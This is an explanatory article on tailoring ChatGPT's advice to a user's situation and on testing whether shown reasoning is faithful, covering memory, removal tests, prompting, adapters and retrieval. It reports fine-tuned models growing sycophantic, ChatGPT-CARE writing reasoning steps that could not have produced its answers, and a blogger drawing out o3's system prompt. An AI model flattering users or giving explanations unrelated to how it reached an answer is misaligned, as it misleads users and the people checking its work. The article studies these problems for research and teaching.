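# Making ChatGPT's answers context-specific and its reasoning transparent

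## What ChatGPT has to go on, and what counts as showing its reasoning

ChatGPT is a chatbot that OpenAI released in November 2022. It answers questions, drafts text, writes computer code and searches the web. It runs on a large language model, a program that has learned from enormous amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work on the same principle. People who rely on these systems for advice tend to want answers that fit their own circumstances and an account of how the model arrived at each one. Companies have added custom instructions, file uploads and memory to help tailor answers, and displayed reasoning and citations to help explain them. It is harder to check whether an explanation is accurate than whether an answer fits, because a model can write a sensible reason for an answer even if that reason played no part in producing it.

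### Tokens, weights and context

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. From the text so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, choosing likelier tokens more often, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this until the reply is finished. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned", which could continue with "right", "around" or "back". Because the choice is partly random, the same question can get different answers on different occasions. ChatGPT therefore has a spread of possible answers to a question, and measuring what influences the model requires measuring that spread.

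The probabilities depend on the model's weights and its context. The weights are a very large set of numbers that hold what the model has learned. Early in training, the model's predictions are close to random, and each round of practice on real sentences adjusts the weights slightly to improve them. After training, chatting does not change the weights, which are the same for every user of a given model. The context is everything the model receives when it answers. The weights don't include a particular user's kidney disease, so the model can take it into account only if it appears in the context.

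That context usually holds a good deal more than the user has typed. OpenAI (2024), in a specification of how its models should behave, described a conversation as a list of messages, each labelled as coming from the platform, the developer, the user, the assistant or a tool. In ChatGPT the list can include:

- the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the company or a developer places before the conversation
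- the user's own standing instructions on what to know and how to respond
- the conversation so far, including the model's earlier replies
- uploaded files, web pages and passages that retrieval has found, retrieval being a search through a collection for text related to the question
- memory, meaning facts about the user from earlier chats and other sources
- the reasoning that the model writes for itself before it replies

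OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* lists past chats, saved memories, files in the user's library and connected apps such as Gmail as sources for memory. All of it reaches the model as text. *How ChatGPT Remembers You* reports that when the blogger at Embrace The Red, a security blog, asked ChatGPT's o3 model in 2025 for an overview of its system prompt, the sections on memory and personalization appeared towards the bottom. A model's description of its own instructions is weak evidence taken alone, but the blogger got matching results from two separate accounts.

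Text that doesn't fit within ChatGPT's token limit has no effect on its answer. Based on OpenAI's plan table for September 2026, AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Context Window and Token Limits by Plan (2026)* (2026) puts the limit for fast replies at 27,000 tokens on the free plan, 54,000 on Plus and 128,000 on Pro, and the limit for reasoning models on paid plans at 256,000 or 400,000. These totals cover both input and output. They also include hidden reasoning, and OpenAI tells developers to expect from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens of it per reply.

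### Why the default answer is generic

Answering "Is coffee good for you?" with a reply about antioxidants and alertness will suit most people who ask, but it may be bad advice for someone with high blood pressure. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) examined 3,580 questions from five collections that researchers use to compare language models. About 76% were open-ended, 19% depended on opinion or personal values, and 18% lacked essential information, as in "What is the best team in the league?" A question could fall into more than one category. Three models then separately labeled each question as needing more context or not, and all three labeled 1,881 questions, slightly over half, as needing it. The missing context was information such as the asker's expertise, age, location and purpose.

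A model that receives only the bare question still has to produce something. Probability gives a rough picture of what comes out:

P(answer | question) = Σ P(situation | question) × P(answer | question, situation)

The sum runs over all the situations the asker might be in. Real models follow this only approximately, but it shows why advice that suits most askers dominates, while a warning that matters to one in fifty gets little weight. The average also need not be neutral. Malaviya and colleagues found signs that default answers fit Western, educated, rich users better than others, though their human and model judges agreed only weakly to moderately on this.

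*Safe for Whom?* (Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues, 2025) describes a case in which advice suited to the average user can harm the person asking. A fictional 17-year-old who has only recently regained her weight after anorexia asks how to lose weight without gyms or expensive diet plans. The reply recommends that she weigh herself once or twice a week, measure her waist and eat a little less, and it ends by suggesting that anyone with a history of disordered eating check with a professional. This is fine as general advice, but for her the weighing and measuring are triggers for relapse.

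The researchers put health and finance questions to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, then had another model rate each reply for safety on a seven-point scale, first for a generic user and then for a specific one. Replies that scored 5 for the generic user scored 3 for highly vulnerable users. The size of that drop is somewhat doubtful. Nobody checked the ratings against human experts, and for the second rating the researchers told the rating model that vulnerable users "may score 1 point lower" than the scoring rules suggest, which could account for a good part of the two-point gap. It is easier to believe that the replies were less safe for vulnerable users, given cases like the one above. When the question included up to five facts about the user, the score for the most vulnerable group rose to nearly 4, still below the generic user's 5.

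*When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2026) reports a similar contrast for eight models that read both images and text. Without the user's background, their answers scored about 1 to 1.5 on personalization, and even the best models rarely reached 5 with full background. The models could often spot the hazard in the picture but could not connect it to the person asking, and fell back on phrases like "consult a professional".

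### Three texts that pass for "the reasoning"

The problem has two parts, getting the right facts into the context and showing users who want to know what the model did with them. In the second part, the word "reasoning" can refer to three quite different pieces of writing.

The chain of thought is the text that a model writes before its final answer to work the problem out. A reasoning model is one that developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought. As the programmer Armin Ronacher pointed out in August 2026, the model writes ordinary text into a scratchpad, and special markers separate the scratchpad from the answer so that software can send the two to different places. The chain of thought can be most of what the model writes. In an example from OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API*, a request for a joke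 produced 148 tokens of output, of which 128 were hidden reasoning.

Every token of the answer can depend on the chain of thought, because the chain of thought comes first and joins the context. This makes it a better candidate than any other text for the model's actual reasoning, but doesn't guarantee that the answer depends on it. In the system card for o1, its first reasoning model, OpenAI warned that chains of thought "may not be fully legible and faithful in the future or even now".

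ChatGPT's users do not see this text anyway. They see a reasoning summary, which is a shortened rewriting of it. The developer Simon Willison, in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, objected to the arrangement when it began in 2024, and read one of OpenAI's reasons for it as a wish to stop competitors from training on the raw text. The policy still holds for GPT-6.2 Astra. (OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss models are an exception, and OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* explains to developers which part of the output holds it.)

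A summary can read like someone thinking aloud. OpenAI's guide for developers includes one that accompanies a one-sentence answer to "What is the capital of France?" It is written in the first person and describes considering whether to mention the city's history and art, then deciding to be brief. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* states that a different model from the one doing the thinking writes Claude's summaries, and that the thinking model never sees them. A summary therefore cannot have influenced Claude's answer, and is at best an accurate digest of the thinking that did.

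The last of the three is the after-the-fact explanation. A user reads the answer and asks, "Why did you recommend that?", and the model writes a new passage token by token, as it writes everything else. In OpenAI's API, models before GPT-5.6 dropped the reasoning from earlier turns by default. They had their earlier answer but not the reasoning behind it, so they were in roughly the same position as an outsider guessing at the reasons. Since GPT-5.6, the default has been to keep earlier reasoning, though it does not carry over between model families.

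Sometimes one model explains an answer that another model wrote. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, subscribers to the $200 plan who use up their weekly allowance of GPT-6 Pro move automatically to GPT-5.6. Anyone who asks "why?" just after the switch gets GPT-5.6's explanation of GPT-6's answer.

### Faithful, plausible and complete

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew a distinction that most later work relies on. An explanation is *plausible* to the extent that it convinces people, and *faithful* to the extent that it accurately reflects how the model reached its decision. They were writing about older systems, many of which highlighted the input words that supposedly mattered most, but the distinction doesn't depend on the type of system.

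An explanation can help people use a model without being at all faithful to how the model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better with the highlights than without them, because sensible-looking highlights go with correct answers, but none of the highlights show what the model did. Asking people whether an explanation seems right doesn't test faithfulness either, because anyone able to tell would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the danger with a judge who reads a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing reason that played no part in the prediction.

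After-the-fact explanations are especially prone to this. Jacovi and Goldberg discuss systems in which a separate component learns from human-written explanations to generate new ones. The component learns to sound like a person giving reasons, but nothing ensures that its output reflects the decision it is supposed to explain. ChatGPT uses a single model instead of two parts, but that model has also learned from many human explanations what a good reason for a given answer looks like.

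An explanation is *complete* if it omits no important influence on the answer, and a true explanation can still be incomplete. Below a personalized reply, ChatGPT may list sources that contributed, such as a past chat or a saved memory, but OpenAI notes that the list may not show every factor that shaped the response. The list under a restaurant recommendation would be faithful but incomplete if it showed a saved memory that the user is vegetarian but left out an old chat about money troubles that shaped the choice just as much.

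Any explanation short enough to read loses some information, so Jacovi and Goldberg want to grade faithfulness by degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose. For someone acting on advice, a sensible standard is that the explanation should include whatever would change their mind about the advice.

### The removal test

Rereading an explanation will not reveal whether it is faithful. An experiment can, at least in part: take one item out of the context, ask the question again, and see how much the answer changes. In symbols, the effect of the item is

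P(answer | question, item) − P(answer | question)

Here "answer" means a class of replies, such as all those that advise against a drug, whatever their wording. The idea is older than ChatGPT. Jacovi and Goldberg describe "erasure", in which researchers delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check that the decision changes. They also describe comprehensiveness, a more formal measure of the same thing.

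A user with chronic kidney disease might ask whether ibuprofen is all right for a sore back. Doctors usually tell such patients to avoid it because it can reduce blood flow to the kidneys. The numbers below are invented.

| What the context holds besides the question | Replies that advise against ibuprofen |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% |
| The kidney disease | 95% |
| The kidney disease and a remark that the user "always takes it" | 60% |

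Mentioning the disease raises the rate of warnings by 85 percentage points, so the model is clearly using that information. Adding the remark lowers the rate by 35 points, even though it carries hardly any medical information, because a habit of taking the drug does not make it safe.

Suppose the user asks for the model's reasons. When it has advised against ibuprofen, it cites the kidney disease, and the first comparison supports that. When it has said ibuprofen is fine, it explains that a low dose for a few days is a small risk. This explanation would sound plausible to a reader, but it leaves out the remark, which raised the share of replies giving the go-ahead from 5% to 40%. If the model had also cited the user's age, and deleting the age from the context didn't change the percentages, that reason would be false.

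So the same procedure shows both whether the model used a piece of context, which someone wanting a tailored answer needs to know, and whether a stated reason is true. It can test a stated reason because "I advised against it because of your kidney disease" implies that the advice would often have been different without the disease.

The test has to compare rates because replies vary by chance. With 100 replies under each condition, the margin of error on the 35-point drop is about 10 points. With 10 replies, it is over 30 points, so the drop would be barely distinguishable from chance variation. About 35 of every 40 go-aheads happened because of the remark, assuming it never prevents one, but the rates don't show which 35.

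Duplicates cause more trouble in practice. If the kidney disease appears in both the question and a saved memory, deleting only one may leave the answer unchanged, and the disease will wrongly seem not to have mattered. This can easily happen in ChatGPT, where deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory made from it. Items can also interact, so the remark might have no effect for a user with healthy kidneys. A removal test result therefore applies to one item, given the other information present during the test.

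Researchers have adapted the procedure in two ways, and Amii's *Unreliable narrators* (2026) describes both for general readers. Hint tests add a cue that points to one answer and check whether a model that follows the cue reports doing so. Step tests cut or alter the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. The original procedure and both adaptations work only on text that someone can edit, so they can't test what a model absorbed in training. If a model's default advice leans towards well-off Western users, as Malaviya and colleagues suspect, that lean doesn't come from any sentence in the context that a tester could remove.

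## Describing the situation through instructions, examples and fine-tuning

A removal test shows whether a fact in the context changed the answer, but someone has to put the fact there first. Methods range from adding a sentence to the question, which takes almost no effort, to retraining the model, which can take thousands of hours of computing. Most users don't need anything close to retraining.

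### Facts, wording and roles

The easiest method is to state the task, who the answer is for and what limits apply. Someone asking about a sore back might add that they are 61, have chronic kidney disease, take blood pressure tablets and can't see a doctor before Monday. Each of these facts rules out situations that the model's answer would otherwise try to cover. A fact is worth including if it would change a professional's answer.

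*Medical Knowledge Is Not All You Need* (2026) measured how much added background improves answers to questions about wound care. Seven models answered under the same instructions while the researchers added background in stages. With only the context of the interaction, 68% of answers were faulty on average. Adding a description of the procedure lowered this to 63%, and adding the patient's aftercare handout lowered it to 55%, so over half the answers were still faulty. The description of the procedure also seemed to shift errors towards premature answers.

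Wording can matter even when the facts stay the same. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) held the clinical content of consultations fixed and varied the patient's education, fluency, occupation and mood. Broken language lowered diagnostic accuracy substantially, a blue-collar occupation also lowered it, and mood had only a modest effect. Phrasing also affects which model people should choose. *From Feelings to Metrics* (2026) rewrote test prompts to suit particular kinds of user, and the rewrites often reversed which of two models was judged better. The judges were language models, and a human check on the rewritten prompts was inconclusive.

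Stock phrases about format seem to help less. *MedPsy* (2026), a report on small medical models, tested a 1.5-billion-weight model on medical exam questions with and without the words "Think step by step" and a required answer format. Before the model had any medical training, these additions raised its average score from 28.4% to 29.5% and its average output from 1,209 tokens to 3,007.

Assigning a role, as in "You are an experienced kidney specialist", takes about as little effort as adding a fact. It puts no new knowledge into the weights, so at best it steers the model towards knowledge it already has. In *Playing Pretend* (2025), Basil, Shapiro and colleagues tested whether roles make answers more accurate, using six models and graduate-level multiple-choice questions. An expert role that matched the subject made no significant difference for five of the six models. Roles such as a layperson,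 a young child or a toddler generally made answers less accurate. Roles are still useful for setting a tone or keeping a customer-service bot on its subject, but for advice, describing the reader probably gives the model more useful information than assigning it a role.

### Worked examples and ChatGPT-CARE

Some requirements are easier to show than to describe. A manager who wants appraisals in the house style can paste in two old ones, each with the notes it was based on, then add the new notes for the model to continue the pattern. Researchers call this few-shot prompting or in-context learning, and it does not change the model's weights. It is useful when the user already has good examples, or when written instructions repeatedly produce answers with the wrong structure. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* advertises the model as the company's best at following existing templates, so a single sample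 document may now help a lot.

ChatGPT-CARE, a 2023 tool, combined instructions and examples to make ChatGPT's advice specific to a patient and its reasoning visible to a doctor. Its developers rewrote US guidelines for outpatient COVID-19 treatment as a graph in Python code. Each node was either a check, such as whether the patient had severe kidney impairment, or a recommendation of Paxlovid, remdesivir, molnupiravir or supportive care. The system prompt contained the graph and a function for finding the path from a patient's checks to a treatment.

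Five worked examples followed. Each started with a description of a patient, then showed how to infer the result of every check and trace the path through the graph. The first used the longest path, and two came from mistakes the tool had made during development. The developers also added irrelevant details to all five and showed how to ignore them.

Two specialists in lung disease and critical care then rated answers from ChatGPT-CARE and plain ChatGPT for 45 invented patients, using both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. They judged ChatGPT-CARE more accurate and clearer on easy, medium and hard cases. Each version of ChatGPT-CARE also made fewer false statements than the plain model it was built on. On easy and medium cases, however, the GPT-4 version made more than plain GPT-3.5, which had avoided them by giving brief, vague answers. Tailoring generally carries this risk because a specific answer makes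 more claims that can be wrong. The comparison also can't show whether the guidelines, the examples or the written steps helped, because ChatGPT-CARE had all three and plain ChatGPT had none.

The developers promised a transparent decision process but tested only whether the explanations were plausible. The physicians judged whether the written reasoning was correct and unambiguous, and they agreed with each other on clarity only 49% of the time. Nobody tested whether changing the result of one check would change the recommended treatment.

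One of the developers' observations suggests that the written steps were sometimes unfaithful. ChatGPT-CARE never ran its Python function, and the model only wrote down what the function would supposedly return. When the developers ran the function in a real Python interpreter, it sometimes returned nothing because the model had supplied checks from two different paths. In most cases, ChatGPT-CARE still gave the correct treatment as the function's output. The developers saw this as a kind of flexibility, but it also means that the procedure shown cannot have produced those answers, although a doctor reading the steps would have thought it had. Running the code would guarantee that the path leads to the treatment, though the model could still get individual checks wrong.

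### Standing instructions

Context that a user keeps retyping is better saved as a standing instruction. Developers put theirs in the system prompt. ChatGPT users have custom instructions, which apply across their chats, and projects, which keep the chats, files and instructions for one subject together. ChatGPT can also save similar facts to memory automatically, but a custom instruction contains exactly what the user wrote. The user can therefore easily test whether a line affects the answers by deleting it and asking the same question in a new chat.

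How well people rate a model's answers can depend on which details about them are in its instructions. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 530 people from 52 countries talk to four versions of Meta's Llama model without knowing which was which. One version had a description of the person in its system prompt. When the description covered only demographic facts such as age, gender and employment, people rated the conversations 52 out of 100 on average. When it also summarized preferences they had expressed two years earlier, the average was 59, about the same as for a version given no information about them.

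So a user's age and job title may be a poor use of the space unless the questions depend on them. It is better used for how the user likes to be answered and for facts that stay relevant, such as a chronic illness. People also seem more comfortable stating their preferences than having them inferred. In the same study, they rated methods that rely on explicit input at 74 out of 100 for acceptability, and methods that infer preferences from data such as chat history at 53.

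### Getting the model to ask

Standing instructions only help when the user knows what to put in them, and patients often don't. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Sayres, Hao and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which models did well on medical scenarios when given the full details, but less than half as well when laypeople acted out the same scenarios with them. The laypeople had trouble supplying the necessary details. The obvious remedy is for the model to ask for what is missing, but ChatGPT-CARE didn't do that. When one description left out whether the patient could get remdesivir, the GPT-3.5 version assumed that they could and the GPT-4 version assumed that they couldn't.

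Much of the recent research measuring whether models ask for missing information uses HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations that OpenAI released in 2025. Physicians wrote criteria for judging the reply to each conversation, and each criterion can add or subtract up to 10 points. A reply's score is the share of the available points that it earns. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) describes seven themes. One of them, context-seeking, covers conversations where important clinical details are missing and the model should notice and ask. Replies in this theme also earn points for accuracy, completeness and clarity, so a context-seeking score of 70% doesn't mean that the model asked 70% of the time.

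The newest scores for this theme, from November 2026, are for small open models. *MedPsy* reports 71.7% for its own 4-billion-weight model and 58.7% for Google's MedGemma, which is nearly seven times as large. On the 1,000 hardest conversations, its own model scored 63.3% and MedGemma 42.0%. These scores depend heavily on which model does the grading. One system in the same report scored 77 overall with the most lenient grader and 58 with the strictest, so scores from different papers are hard to compare.

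For the leading models, the evidence is good but less specific. In *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*, Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) ran 500 single-message HealthBench prompts and graded the replies on criteria that physicians had agreed on. GPT-5 scored 97.0% and came first or joint first in all seven themes. In OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), a panel of physicians found that GPT-5.5 Instant less often failed to seek needed context than older models or physicians who wrote replies to the same conversations, but OpenAI did not report the failure rate.

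Harder cases leave more room for improvement. The *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026), from the Korean company NAVER, puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 38.6% and Claude Opus 5 at 38.3% on the hard conversations, across all themes and with reasoning switched off. NAVER's own model, KMed-31B, scored 41.9%, but largely by writing more. A long reply can pick up points by mentioning everything, so the report also applies a correction:

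adjusted score = score − c × (length in characters − 2,000)

For the hard set, c is 0.0000784, which takes about 16 points off a 4,100-character reply. KMed-31B's replies averaged about that length, and its score fell to 25.3%. GPT-5.6 Sol's replies averaged 1,700 characters, and its score rose to 41.2%.

Two other tests come closer to measuring how often models notice missing information. *PSEBench* (2026) gave models 1,362 patient-safety cases, each missing a fact, and explicitly offered the option of asking a question. Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.5 models mostly asked exactly one question per case. Models specialized for medicine almost never asked. Llama-3.1-8B, a small general model, asked four or more questions in most cases, but rarely about the missing fact. Models may ask less often in ordinary chat, where asking isn't listed as an option.

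In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 answered 92 of 100 complete exam questions correctly. The researchers then removed either the right answer or the necessary background, added an option indicating that it was missing, and told the model to choose that option if it fitted best. Claude still gave a confident wrong answer 18 times out of 100 in one condition and 20 in the other.

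It is less clear whether asking questions improves the final answer. *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) cites a 2024 benchmark called MediQ, in which telling models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. The NAVER team got the opposite result with a short standing instruction to ask focused questions when a missing fact could change the answer, to otherwise give useful guidance and state its assumptions, and to check the request itself for mistakes. All four models they tried scored higher with the instruction on HealthBench Professional, a related test, even after the correction for length.

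The difference may come from newer models, a more selective instruction, or the scoring, since MediQ scores depended on the diagnosis, while HealthBench responses can earn points for asking questions. More questions aren't always better. In *MedRoundsQA*, extending the interview beyond a short one barely improved diagnoses, because models mostly used the extra turns to ask low-value questions.

Users like being asked about their situation. Sayres and colleagues at Google adapted Gemini 2.5 Flash to ask such questions and had 130 people try it on their own health questions alongside the ordinary version. Participants rated the adapted model as more helpful and better tailored to them. Its interface also differed, showing the best answer so far in a separate column, so the model's questions may not fully explain the higher ratings. The study didn't measure whether the advice was right.

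An everyday user can easily add a line like NAVER's to the custom instructions, telling ChatGPT to ask up to three questions if the answers would change its advice, and otherwise to list its assumptions. The user can then easily test a listed assumption by contradicting it and seeing whether the advice changes. Developers can go further and make clarification a separate step. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) describes software that compares the question with a graph of medical knowledge, works out which missing fact would separate the remaining possibilities and asks for it before a language model writes the answer.

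### Fine-tuning with small adapters

Fine-tuning means training an existing model on examples of the wanted behavior, which changes its weights. ChatGPT's users can't do this to the model behind the app, but developers can do it with open-weight models, whose weights anyone may download. Fine-tuning makes the most sense when the same kind of task recurs thousands of times and better instructions no longer help. Privacy can be another reason. NAVER built KMed-31B for hospitals that are not allowed to send patient data outside and so need a model small enough to run on their own machines.

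Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so many developers train a low-rank adapter instead, a method known as LoRA. Much of a language model consists of large matrices, or grids of weights, that turn one list of numbers into another. A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 weights, about 16.8 million. The adapter leaves this matrix, W, alone and adds the product of two thin ones:

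new output = Wx + BAx

Here x is the incoming list of 4,096 numbers. A has 8 rows and 4,096 columns and reduces the list to 8 numbers. B has 4,096 rows and 8 columns and expands those 8 back to 4,096. Together they have 2 × 8 × 4,096 = 65,536 weights, 1/256 as many as the original matrix. The 8 is the adapter's rank, which limits how much the adapter can change because every correction has to pass through those 8 numbers. A model with 32 layers and adapters on four such matrices in each would need about 8.4 million extra weights, or around 17 megabytes at two bytes each, small enough to store a separate set for each customer.

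Generating the training examples tends to take more computing time than the training itself. *MedPsy* reports using about 250 hours of processor time on Nvidia H100 chips to train its models and about 8,000 to generate the data. Including failed runs and evaluation, the project used around 30,000 hours.

The choice of example answers also affects what the model learns. The MedPsy team trained three copies of one small model on the same 170,000 prompts and varied only which larger model had written the answers. The copies' average scores on medical exams differed by at most 0.41 points, but their scores on HealthBench, which tests how a model handles open-ended conversations, ranged from 59.5 to 71.0.

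Fine-tuning can turn an instruction into a habit. NAVER used its instruction about missing facts to generate 50,000 model answers and trained on them, so that KMed-31B would behave that way without the instruction in its context. But training for one thing can damage another. *KMed-31B Technical Report* cites a project whose training raised a model's score on the hard HealthBench conversations from 9.5 to 33.2 while its accuracy on a difficult medical exam fell from 22.4% to 17.6%. (Training can also aim at better explanations, which raises different problems.)

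### Adapting weights to one person

Because adapters are small, each user could in principle have one. *PROTTT* (Park, Bhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a model of 0.6 billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. The method splits a user's past writing into chunks of up to 2,048 tokens and, after each chunk, adjusts the user's adapter slightly to predict that text better. Predicting someone's posts doesn't necessarily teach a model much about the person, so the researchers first trained a shared starting point on other users, until an adapter that began there and was adjusted on someone's history could help the model write an accurate profile of that person.

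ProTTT scored 0.624 at predicting which arguments would persuade a given user, where guessing would score 0.5. Putting the user's whole history in the prompt scored 0.475. ProTTT also cut the prompt from about 18,900 tokens to 748 and the time per reply from 274 milliseconds to 26. However, retrieving relevant records did better on one recommendation test, with 49% correct against ProTTT's 33%. These results don't show that ChatGPT would gain from the same method, because the model tested was small and such models get little out of a long prompt.

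Park and colleagues also tested personalization with the user's information removed. Removing the person's history lowered ProTTT's persuasion score from 0.624 to 0.518. An earlier method called P2P scored 0.570 with the user's information and 0.571 without it, so its advantage over the plain model on that task did not measurably depend on that information.

In the main comparison by Kirk and colleagues, all four versions of Llama answered a participant's opening message, and the participant picked a favorite.

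| Version | Chosen first | Average length of first reply |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned, with a part learned from the person's own ratings | 31.8% | 355 characters |
| Fine-tuned on everyone's ratings | 28.5% | 355 characters |
| Generic | 22.0% | 306 characters |
| Description of the person in the system prompt | 17.7% | 262 characters |

People preferred both fine-tuned versions to prompting, but most of that advantage didn't come from tuning to the individual. The gap between the individually fine-tuned version and the generic one was at the edge of statistical significance, and it wasn't significant in the rankings people gave after longer conversations. Longer replies were also more likely to be chosen, with each extra 100 characters multiplying the odds by about 1.6. Once the researchers allowed for prompting's shorter replies, its disadvantage in choices and rankings largely disappeared,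 while the individually fine-tuned version still led the generic one.

That lead also measures what people enjoy rather than how well an answer fits their circumstances. Fine-tuning made the models more specific, which people rewarded most. It also made them more sycophantic, or more willing to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of accuracy, and people rewarded that too. The models were small or mid-sized versions of Llama, so the low score for prompting may not carry over to ChatGPT, which is likely to make better use of a description.

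Prompting also makes it easier to see why the model gave an answer, because a user can read each line of the custom instructions and correct or delete it. An adapter stores the same information as thousands or millions of numbers, and no single number represents a fact such as kidney disease. Developers can switch off the whole adapter, as Park and colleagues did, but to remove one fact they generally have to rebuild the adapter from a history that omits it. In the version by Kirk and colleagues that learned from everyone's ratings, developers can't switch off one person's influence, because a single set of weights combines what it learned from all participants.

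Asking the model what it has stored about a user is a poor substitute for reading that information directly. When Park and colleagues asked ProTTT to describe a user, with the adapter at three-quarters strength, it produced about eight claims. On average, the person's history supported 5.7 of them, 1.0 was too generic to count, and 1.3 were unsupported or contradicted the history. Park and colleagues argue that any real product of this kind should let users inspect, correct and delete their information.

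## Supplying documents and checking that the answer rests on them

A lease, a set of medical records or a company's policies won't fit into a custom instruction, but a user can upload them, and a developer can connect a model to thousands of such documents. The documents supply facts that the model's weights don't hold. The user can also check an answer against them, provided that the answer came from them.

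### How retrieval picks passages

Software can put an entire short document into the context. For a long document or a large collection, it usually uses retrieval, which selects a few passages for each question.

The software first splits the documents into passages, often of a paragraph or less. A separate program called an embedding model then turns each passage into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training has adjusted this program so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The question gets a vector too, and the software ranks the passages by their cosine similarity to it:

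cosine similarity = (q · p) / (|q| × |p|)

Here q is the question's vector and p is a passage's vector. The top of the fraction is the sum of the products of their matching numbers. The bottom is the product of the vectors' lengths, where a vector's length is the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. A result of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, while 0 means that they are at right angles, which usually indicates unrelated texts. The highest-ranked passages go into the context with the question.

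Suppose a tenant uploads a lease and asks, "Can I keep a dog?" Real vectors contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but this example uses invented vectors with three. The question's vector is (2, 2, 1), which has a length of 3.

| Passage | Vector | q · p | Length | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clause 12: "Tenants may keep one pet with the landlord's written consent." | (2, 1, 2) | 8 | 3 | 8 / (3 × 3) = 0.89 |
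| Courtyard rules: "Dogs must be on a leash." | (2, 3, 6) | 16 | 7 | 16 / (3 × 7) = 0.76 |
| Clause 31: "Clause 12 does not apply above the second floor." | (−1, 2, 2) | 4 | 3 | 4 / (3 × 3) = 0.44 |

The courtyard rule has the largest q · p, but only because its vector is longer, and dividing by the lengths removes that advantage. If the software inserts the best two passages, clause 12 and the courtyard rule, the model will probably tell the tenant that a dog is fine with written consent. This leaves out clause 31, which takes that right away from anyone on the third floor but ranks last because it mentions neither dogs nor pets. Cosine similarity measures whether two texts are about the same thing, so retrieval is prone to missing exceptions, definitions and cross-references that would change the answer.

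Working systems often add more stages. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that answers questions from Wikipedia. It splits the articles into 100-token passages and puts the article's title at the start of each, so that a passage about "its population" still names the city. A keyword search picks 30 candidates, a slower but more accurate model reranks them, and the top five go into the context.

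### Pasting in the whole document

Pasting in the entire lease would put clause 31 in front of the model. The usual objection is that models use long inputs badly.

The position of the relevant passage in the input used to matter a great deal. In "Lost in the Middle" (2023), GPT-3.5 could lose more than 20 points of accuracy when the passage it needed was in the middle. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with newer models in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*. They gave each model 20 documents, only one of which held the answer, and moved that document between five positions from first to last. GPT-5.2's accuracy in English varied by 2.1 points between its best and worst positions, which could easily be chance with 500 questions. The smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, varied by 6.8 points in English and 9.8 in Spanish. Switching on reasoning made DeepSeek's accuracy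 more even across positions. However, the other 19 documents were random, while a real search returns passages on the same subject as the question, which are harder to tell apart.

Long inputs are still a problem for some tasks. In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of length from the difficulty of finding the right passage. They put everything needed to solve a problem at the start of the input, the question at the end, and thousands of tokens of irrelevant essays in between. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could still recite the information exactly for 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems, but its accuracy in solving them fell by 24.2%.

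Accuracy could fall even when the filler was blank space, although the size of the effect varied widely. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 7 points on school math and 1 point on the multiple-choice problems. Claude 3.5 lost 67.6 points on the multiple-choice problems, falling to about 15%. Guessing would have scored 25%, so Claude had probably stopped giving usable answers rather than started reasoning badly. Hong, Troynikov and Huber found in *Context Rot* that 18 models of the same period were less reliable on longer inputs, even for simple tasks. They work at Chroma, which makes retrieval software and so has an interest in the result.

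*ATLAS* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 mostly newer models on inputs of 8,000 to a million tokens. Extending the range from 128,000 tokens to a million lowered overall scores by 24.3% on average, but by only 8.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Scores fell most on tasks that resemble work with documents. GPT-5.2's score fell from 88 to 47 for finding items in a long text and from 75 to 31 for picking out the passages that answer a question, but it was still 98 for learning from examples. Some of the drop may come from missing text, because the researchers cut the middle out of inputs too long for a model to accept.

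The best models have since become much better at finding items in long texts. OpenAI uses a test where a model must return the right one of eight similar items hidden in a very long text. On texts of about 512,000 to a million tokens, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 73.8% and GPT-6 Astra 96.3%. On texts half that length, Astra scored 100%.

Models may still struggle to do something complicated with what they find in a long input. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) tested models on inputs of 128,000 to 365,000 tokens. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, generally did well on the easier tasks, but every model's performance collapsed as the tasks got harder.

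For a single lease or contract, pasting the whole text into a current model is usually safer than retrieving parts of it, because a missed exception does more harm than extra text. Retrieval makes more sense for a large collection or for a document that exceeds the token limit.

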